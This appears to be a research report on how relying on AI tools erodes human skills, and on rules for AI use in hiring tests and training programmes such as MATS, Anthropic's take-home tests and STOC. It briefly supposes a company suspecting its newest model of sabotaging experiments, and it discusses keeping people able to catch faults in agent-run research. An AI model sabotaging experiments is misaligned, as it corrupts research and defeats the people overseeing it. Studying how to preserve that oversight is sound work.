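van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply be moving their effort to other parts of the job, and compare AI to calculators and autopilot. Calculators support their argument better than autopilot does, given how the pilots in the simulator coped without their navigation computer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also sets the Polish result against a large body of pooled research on earlier technologies that points the other way. That is a good reason not to assume that every new tool makes people worse, but coding agents differ from calculators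 in ways that matter.

### When losing a skill does harm

Four conditions seem to separate the harmful losses from the harmless ones, although they come from comparing only a handful of cases.

The most obvious difference between professions is whether people must take over when the tool fails. A pilot has to fly the plane at once, with whatever skill they have left, while a programmer with a broken compiler can wait. Retraining after a failure helps only if the work can wait until the training takes effect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which people lose 10% of their checking ability each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To still be good enough in the fourth month, they have to start with 1 / 0.9³, or 1.37 times, the ability they need.

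The effect of losing a skill also depends on whether people need that skill to judge the output. A rough estimate is enough to catch a mistake made on a calculator, but an endoscopist has to be able to find growths to notice that the AI has missed one, so losing that skill also means losing the ability to check the AI's work.

How soon an error becomes visible affects how much damage it does and how much people learn from it. A pilot who gets a stall warning knows within seconds that something is wrong. A missed adenoma may become cancer years later, so the doctor gets no useful feedback at the time.

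Finally, harm is less likely if people can schedule practice. Pilots can use a simulator, but surgical trainees who need live experience depend on a surgeon giving up the controls. Practice also helps only if it covers the part of the skill that fades.

### Experiment code, statistics and literature reading

By these standards, alignment researchers can safely lose part of each skill:

| Work | Probably safe to lose | Needed to judge the output | When errors show | Possible practice |
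|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment code | Writing routine scripts from memory | Tracing what a program does to the data | At once if it crashes, perhaps never if the result looks plausible | Building a small experiment by hand, finding planted faults |
| Statistical analysis | Working out tests by hand, remembering commands | Knowing what a test assumes and which observations are independent | When someone tries to repeat the result | Analysing simulated data with a known answer |
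| Literature reading | Searching by keyword, formatting references | Noticing what a summary leaves out | When somebody knows the missing paper | Reading a paper in full before its summary |

Researchers rarely have to take over as suddenly as pilots do. If an agent is unavailable, they can use another model or wait a day. The exception is when they stop trusting the models. A company that suspects its newest model of sabotaging experiments may have to decide quickly whether to keep using it, and people who can still investigate without its help would be very valuable.

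Unlike a compiler, a coding agent decides part of what the program should do. It fills in whatever the request leaves open, and may fill it in differently the next time. A research group also can't leave all the checking to a few specialists, as programmers do with assembly. A specialist can fix the shared code that sends prompts to a model, but whether a particular experiment has the right control depends on what that experiment is for.

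Researchers have already lost one statistical skill without harm, since few can still fit a regression by hand. They still need to notice when observations aren't independent, as in the deception example, because software will print a standard error either way. This is the easiest of the three skills to practise, because a researcher can simulate data with a known answer and find out within minutes whether the analysis recovers it.

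Literature reading may be the easiest skill to lose without noticing. A researcher can check a summary's claims against the paper, but that check won't reveal an omitted limitation or an uncited earlier experiment. Research judgment would suffer too, since some of the disagreements in the *TASTE* study came from misreadings and ignorance of earlier work.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Errors in alignment research can surface much later than errors in a cockpit. The harm from an adenoma missed during a colonoscopy also appears late, but a hospital can calculate its adenoma detection rate every month. No research group has an equivalent figure for the flawed experiments its members miss, and there may be no simple way to produce one, so their checking could get worse for years without anyone knowing.

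Tests with planted faults could provide one. Gan and Gan propose scoring such tests with a standard measure of how well people tell faulty work from sound work:

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If false alarms were not counted, someone who flags everything would get a perfect score. A person who catches half the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound experiments has a d′ of 1.645.

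With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of that score is about 0.25. The score would have to drop by about 0.7 between two such tests for us to be reasonably confident that someone had got worse. A drop that large means catching roughly 24% of the faults instead of 50%, at the same rate of false alarms. If each case takes 15 minutes, one test takes 50 hours. Pooling results across people would help, but a small alignment group could still detect only a severe decline.

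The tools also keep improving. The 747 pilots had to be ready to take over much the same tasks for years, so they knew what to practise. An alignment researcher who spends a month learning to debug one kind of AI mistake may find that the next model no longer makes it. Some deskilling will therefore not matter, as with assembly, and trying to preserve every skill would waste a lot of time.

But a better tool can leave people less prepared for its failures. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses people and an automated checker to find errors, and decides how much practice to pay for. With a fairly weak checker, the organisation keeps people in full practice, and they catch 75% of errors when the checker first fails. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors in normal times but keeps no routine practice, and people catch only 21.5% when the checker fails. These numbers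 come from assumed costs and rates of forgetting, not from a real organisation.

In the model, the organisation with the best checker still has lower costs overall, and its people recover most of the gap within ten periods of retraining. Researchers can often postpone a decision, so this trade may be sensible for a tool whose failures are obvious. It is much worse if the checker starts to miss a new kind of error and nobody notices, because then nobody knows to start retraining.

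### Which remedies worked

Professions have recommended many remedies for deskilling but tested few of them. In aviation, the FAA encouraged manual flying, but three years later, in 2016, a US government auditor found that the agency wasn't well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, according to Gan and Gan. The FAA couldn't tell whether pilots were flying manually more often or whether doing so helped.

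Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots in a study that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did, though pilots who fly more often may also differ in other ways. US rules require airline pilots to make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, but these mostly exercise the hand-eye skills that pilots retain best. US nuclear reactor operators face a stricter rule. They must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they return. They also take an annual operating test, which is closer to what researchers would need because it measures performance.

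Practice with faults didn't clearly help pilots in the NASA simulator. Seven of the 16 said that their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. The comparison is weak because there were so few pilots, but research groups that plant faults in experiments should probably vary them.

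Doctors have proposed regular sessions without AI, but nobody seems to have tested whether they prevent deskilling. The Polish endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate fell. At the Japanese centre, where half the rooms had no AI, the detection rate did not fall. If the Polish decline was a real loss of skill, it suggests that working unaided part of the time isn't enough by itself, and that doctors may also need feedback on what they miss.

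Telling people to be careful seems to achieve little. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented people, including experts, from deferring to imperfect decision aids. Simulation has a better record in medical education, where simulators combined with deliberate practice have taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Because this evidence is about learning a skill, it is more relevant to newcomers than to experienced researchers trying to keep one.

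Shadow learning worked for some surgical trainees, but they had to find the practice for themselves, and a hospital could hardly adopt a policy of letting trainees struggle with patients unsupervised. A mentor in an alignment group can schedule this kind of practice openly, because a newcomer who spends a week failing to get a small experiment to work uses some time and computing power but puts nobody in danger.

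## Rules on AI use in training programmes and work tests

AI has made it harder to decide who should get a place in a training programme. The World Bank used to test applicants for research assistant jobs by giving them a dataset, a task in the statistical languages Stata or R, and a set number of hours. According to its *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world*, clear, working code was long a reasonable sign of technical skill. An applicant with an AI agent can now submit such code without understanding it.

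Some programmes and employers forbid AI to measure unaided skill. Others allow it and judge the result, or ask people to explain what they submitted. The same organisation may apply different rules at different stages.

### Rules that forbid AI

MATS does not let applicants use language models to write any part of an application, unless a particular form or work test allows it. It monitors for AI use and may disqualify anyone who breaks the rule.

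In the summer 2026 MATS round, about 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who reached the last stage of the empirical track took a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists four grades, from "Exceeds" to "Below expectations", and a separate label, "Cheated", for people flagged for misusing AI tools.

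Such a label is hard to apply fairly. Suppose 10% of the 394 applicants had cheated, and MATS caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 2% of the honest applicants. It would flag about 32 cheaters and 7 honest applicants, so nearly one in five accusations would be false, and it would miss about 8 cheaters.

MATS also used a language model to grade the first stage of that round. If the model gave higher scores to AI-written prose, anyone who broke the rule without getting caught would have had an advantage.

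Anthropic has relaxed its rules on written applications. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's job advertisements asked people not to use AI assistants when they applied, because it wanted to assess their "non-AI-assisted communication skills". By 10 July, it had replaced this ban with separate rules for each stage, which it published in Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025):

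| Stage | Rule on AI | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| CV and application questions | Applicants write the first draft, then may use Claude to refine it | To see their real experience |
| Take-home tests | No AI unless the instructions allow it | To assess their own skills and strengths |
| Preparing for interviews | Encouraged | To help them research the company and practise |
| Live interviews | No AI unless Anthropic allows it | To see how they think in real time |

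Letting everyone polish their writing with AI helps people who have good ideas but write poor English. It also makes style a worse guide to quality. nielsrolf writes in *nielsrolf's Shortform* that reviewing more than 100 applications in a week, almost all polished with Claude, made it obvious how little style had to do with content.

A ban on AI in take-home tests depends mostly on candidates' honesty, so people who obey it may lose places to people who don't. Live interviews are easier to supervise, but candidates can still cheat. *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, by Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, describes candidates who used AI in real time to answer screening questions and others who used filters to change their appearance on video calls. Cheating would be harder if candidates took tests in person on the employer's computer, but someone would have to pay for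 travel.

Banning AI makes most sense when a test measures knowledge that people need to judge an agent's work. An applicant who can't explain unaided why a classifier's training and test prompts shouldn't share templates probably won't notice when an agent makes that mistake. There is much less reason to ban AI from a test of how fast someone can write a routine training script.

### Nanda's research task

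Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors fellows at MATS, strongly recommended that applicants in August 2025 use language models for coding, writing or anything else in their work test. The test was meant to show how well someone would do research with the tools they would really use. Applicants to Nanda's stream spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose, and could spend up to two more hours on a summary.

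Applicants were still responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and Nanda warned that careless AI prose would lead to rejection. A strong application needed an interesting problem, sound decisions, scepticism about the results and a clear account of them. An agent could help with all of these, but in August 2025 it was unlikely to produce a convincing application by itself. Agents have improved so much since then that the same task may now be a weaker test of the applicant.

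Nanda also assessed applicants after the task. About 32 went on to a paid five-week online programme, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Roughly eight of them then got a place in the main programme, largely on the strength of the sprint. A lack of understanding is probably harder to hide from a partner for two weeks than from a reader of one document.

The drawback is that a 12-hour task is difficult to fit around a full-time job or caring for children, and most people who do it won't get in. Nanda tried to make the work useful to them anyway, and reports that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career.

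Allowing AI can also favour people who can afford better models. Nanda recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because it was free, and supplied a large file of relevant papers and code documentation to load into it. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since applicants could still pay for other tools.

### Anthropic's performance-engineering test

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Tristan Hume explains how successive Claude models overtook applicants on one of Anthropic's take-home tests. Hume works on performance engineering at Anthropic, which means making models train and run faster. Applicants had four hours to speed up a program running on a simulated processor, and were scored on how few clock cycles it took. They could use AI, which Anthropic doesn't usually allow on take-home tests.

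About 1,000 people took the test over its first year and a half, and most of the current team was hired through it. One early applicant scored far above everyone else and, soon after being hired, worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, so the test also helped people with little on their CVs.

When a test allows AI, anyone can submit the agent's output, so the test can only distinguish between applicants who can beat the agent's score. On one such test, by May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole job to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then outperformed almost all applicants within the time limit, although the test could still identify the strongest ones.

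Hume found the point at which Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the starting point of a second version of the test. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, applicants now started with a program about eight times as fast as the original (18,532 cycles instead of 147,734). Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, because scheduling the longer test was delaying hiring by weeks.

The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that the processor's memory made further progress impossible. Most people reached the same wrong conclusion. When Hume told Claude what cycle count was achievable, it found a way round the problem. After two hours it had matched the best human score, which came from someone who had used Claude heavily. Giving the hint took Hume almost no effort, but it required knowing the problem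 well.

Hume later released the original test to the public, with scores comparable to those on the second version:

| Attempt | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours with extra computing power | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 1,790 |
| Best applicant in two hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computing power | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computing power | 1,487 |
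| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with an improved set-up | 1,363 |

The table also shows how much unequal access can matter. After two hours with extra computing power, Opus 4.5 needed 12% fewer cycles than in an ordinary session, enough to beat the best applicant comfortably. An employer could reduce the advantage of greater access by giving every applicant the same model and budget.

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume rejected this, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still did useful work alongside AI on the job and should be able to show that in a test. Others suggested requiring applicants to do much better than Claude alone. But people usually spent half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, and by then Claude would be so far ahead that their best strategy might be to watch Claude work.

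Hume then tried a different problem, based on a difficult real task that involved rearranging data in a processor's memory. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut that Hume hadn't thought of. When Hume changed the problem to rule out the shortcut, the model solved the new version too once it had more time to reason. Many engineers had worked on similar problems, so the model had probably seen plenty of examples in training.

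The replacement is a set of puzzles that applicants have to solve in as few instructions as possible, using a tiny and very unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it. Applicants can still use AI, for instance to build a debugging tool, and part of the test is whether they recognise that building one is worth the time.

Hume regrets that the puzzles look less like the job. Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. These skills are hard to test objectively in a short time. Choosing a task because Claude fails at it could therefore favour people who are good at odd puzzles over those who are good at checking Claude's work.

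Early scores on the puzzles correlate well with the quality of applicants' past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues outscored every applicant. These results are encouraging, but they don't yet show how well the people hired will do. The puzzles may also stop being useful, since newer models have long since overtaken Opus 4.5. Elicit had the same problem when Opus 4.5 came out and almost immediately solved the new take-home test Elicit had written.

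An alignment group could instead give applicants an agent's finished experiment, with its code, logs and write-up, and ask whether they believe the conclusion. Their answers would be harder to score than a cycle count, and agents may eventually learn to do the task well. But it would test a skill that researchers need, and the group could plant different faults in each round. Elicit already considers reviewing AI-written code an increasingly important engineering skill, and finds it easy to notice when candidates lack it.

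### Asking people to explain their work

Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software with volunteer mentors. Pipeline Mag's *Google Summer of Code's AI Rules Decide Who Checks the Mentees* (2026), an AI-written news report, describes a study of the programme by a group that included Google staff who run it. Some applicants had sent proposals that still contained the chatbot's reply to their request. More polished proposals caused a bigger problem, because mentors could no longer tell which applicants understood their own proposals.

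Pipeline Mag's report concludes that bans on AI-written work are hard to enforce, but that when a rule requires people to explain their work, mentors can check whether they can by asking questions. This takes up the volunteers' time. The report didn't compare projects with different rules, so it doesn't show that projects requiring explanations end up with better newcomers.

The conversations would take a manageable amount of time if programmes held them late enough in the selection process. A 20-minute conversation with each of MATS's 2,200 applicants would take about 733 hours. Talking only to the 600 or so who reached the last stage would take 200 hours, or about two hours for each of 100 mentors. The conversation could cover work the applicant had already submitted, so the applicant wouldn't have to prepare much.

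STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, tried a version of this for 2027. Its organisers worried that AI had made it easy to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that authors would be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. STOC lets authors use AI but requires a video in which at least one of them explains the paper. It also publishes submissions under the authors' names and limits each author to five.

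Under STOC's instructions, the video should last about 20 to 30 minutes and show the presenter. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides, but an author has to give the talk. The video can't add a missing proof or correct an error in the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, so a poor talk could hurt only the papers whose reviewers watch.

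STOC listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if each video had one viewer. Knowing that a reviewer might watch could also discourage some authors from submitting a paper they can't explain.

There is little sign that the rules reduced the number of submissions, although there might have been even more without them. Earlier editions had received about 800 papers, and the organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600. Authors will hear in February 2027 whether their papers have been accepted, so nobody knows yet whether the videos improved the selection.

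A recorded talk is also weaker evidence of understanding than a conversation, because the speaker can rehearse a script that a model wrote. An interviewer could ask an alignment applicant how they split the data, why they chose a particular control, or what result would have changed their mind. An applicant who has only read the agent's report will probably struggle by the second or third question. Nervous applicants may struggle too, so it would be fairer to tell everyone beforehand what kind of questions to expect.

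Conferences also ask authors to disclose their use of AI. STOC requires this for substantial use but not for minor improvements to grammar and clarity. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in its 2026 edition but allows it in the 2027 edition if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the paper (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Disclosure can help reviewers decide where to look for mistakes, but it relies on honesty and doesn't show what the author understood.

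### What selection tests predict

MATS already gives software engineering a modest weight when it scores applicants. For the empirical track in summer 2026, the formula in MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gave research skills 50% of the total, machine-learning engineering 17.5%, software engineering 10.5% and mathematics 7%. Applicants with the highest totals reached the last stage.

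Applicants still have to show that they can build things. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, that used a five-hour take-home research engineering test. MATS's current empirical work test includes a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes two shorter tests, one of coding and one of research taste, that took about 90 minutes each. The applicant didn't think it was possible to prepare much for either.

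There is very little evidence on which tests identify good researchers. MATS found almost no relation between coding scores and mentors' later ratings of the fellows it admitted. It has also compared scores on its taste test with mentors' rankings of applicants. But mentors make those rankings before working with the applicants, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the test picks people who go on to do good research.

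MATS could learn more by randomly assigning applicants to take the same work test with or without AI, then checking which scores better predict mentors' ratings at the end of the fellowship. It would have to admit people using other information, or at least compare applicants only with others who took the same version. With about 60 fellows in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference between the two groups' score-rating correlations only if it were about 0.5 or more, which is very large for this kind of test. MATS would therefore need to combine several cohorts.

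### Whether beginners should write their own code

Training programmes may need different rules from work tests, because a rule that helps select good researchers may not help train them. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, tells participants in its 30-hour research sprints to let agents write all of their code. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* argues that nobody has time to learn both engineering and research in 30 hours, so participants should practise choosing experiments, forming hypotheses and changing their minds when results surprise them, which takes many attempts.

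BlueDot adds that people who spend less time coding can run more experiments and write them up better, and that the write-up leads to feedback and the next opportunity. It also considers coding with AI a skill worth practising in its own right, because models will remain faster than people. BlueDot accepts that writing every line yourself is sometimes appropriate, but not in a 30-hour sprint.

A simple calculation supports BlueDot's position. Suppose a participant keeps six hours for writing, which leaves 24 for experiments. If each experiment takes six hours by hand or two with an agent, the participant can run four by hand or twelve with an agent. Even if a quarter of the agent's experiments had a hidden fault and none of those done by hand did, the participant would get nine sound results with the agent, compared with four by hand.

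But the participant wouldn't know which nine experiments were sound. Surprising results often come from faulty experiments, so a beginner who can't find the fault may change their mind most after the three bad ones.

BlueDot's solution is for participants to have the model that wrote the code summarise it, and to keep asking it questions until they are confident that the code does what they intended. This will catch some faults, but a beginner may become confident too soon. Someone who doesn't know about shared templates or silent fallbacks won't think to ask about them, and the model may make the same mistake in its summary as in its code. Checking a few raw outputs and planting a known effect would be safer, and participants could do both without writing any code.

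The case for writing code by hand first is that it teaches people which questions to ask. The trial with the Trio library gives this some support, but it tested programming, while BlueDot wants participants to learn research taste. Beginners who write their own code also make mistakes, and running only four experiments gives them fewer chances to notice a result that makes no sense.

Selection rules give newcomers another reason to learn to code. MATS advises applicants to improve their engineering, practise coding problems if their stream requires a coding test, and consider technical boot camps such as ARENA and ML4Good. Somebody who lets agents write everything during a sprint may produce an impressive project and still fail the next programme's coding test. If MATS's coding scores predict later performance as weakly as they appear to, some of that practice may be more useful for getting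 into a programme than for doing the research.

A programme can set different rules for different stages. MIT (2026) gives instructors four sample course policies, under which students may use generative AI freely, may use it only for support, must use it, or must not use it. A three-month fellowship has time for more than one of these. Fellows could, for instance, build their first experiment by hand and then use agents. In a 30-hour sprint, even one handwritten experiment could take a fifth of the time, so BlueDot's rule is reasonable there as long as someone experienced checks the data and controls before the participant draws conclusions.
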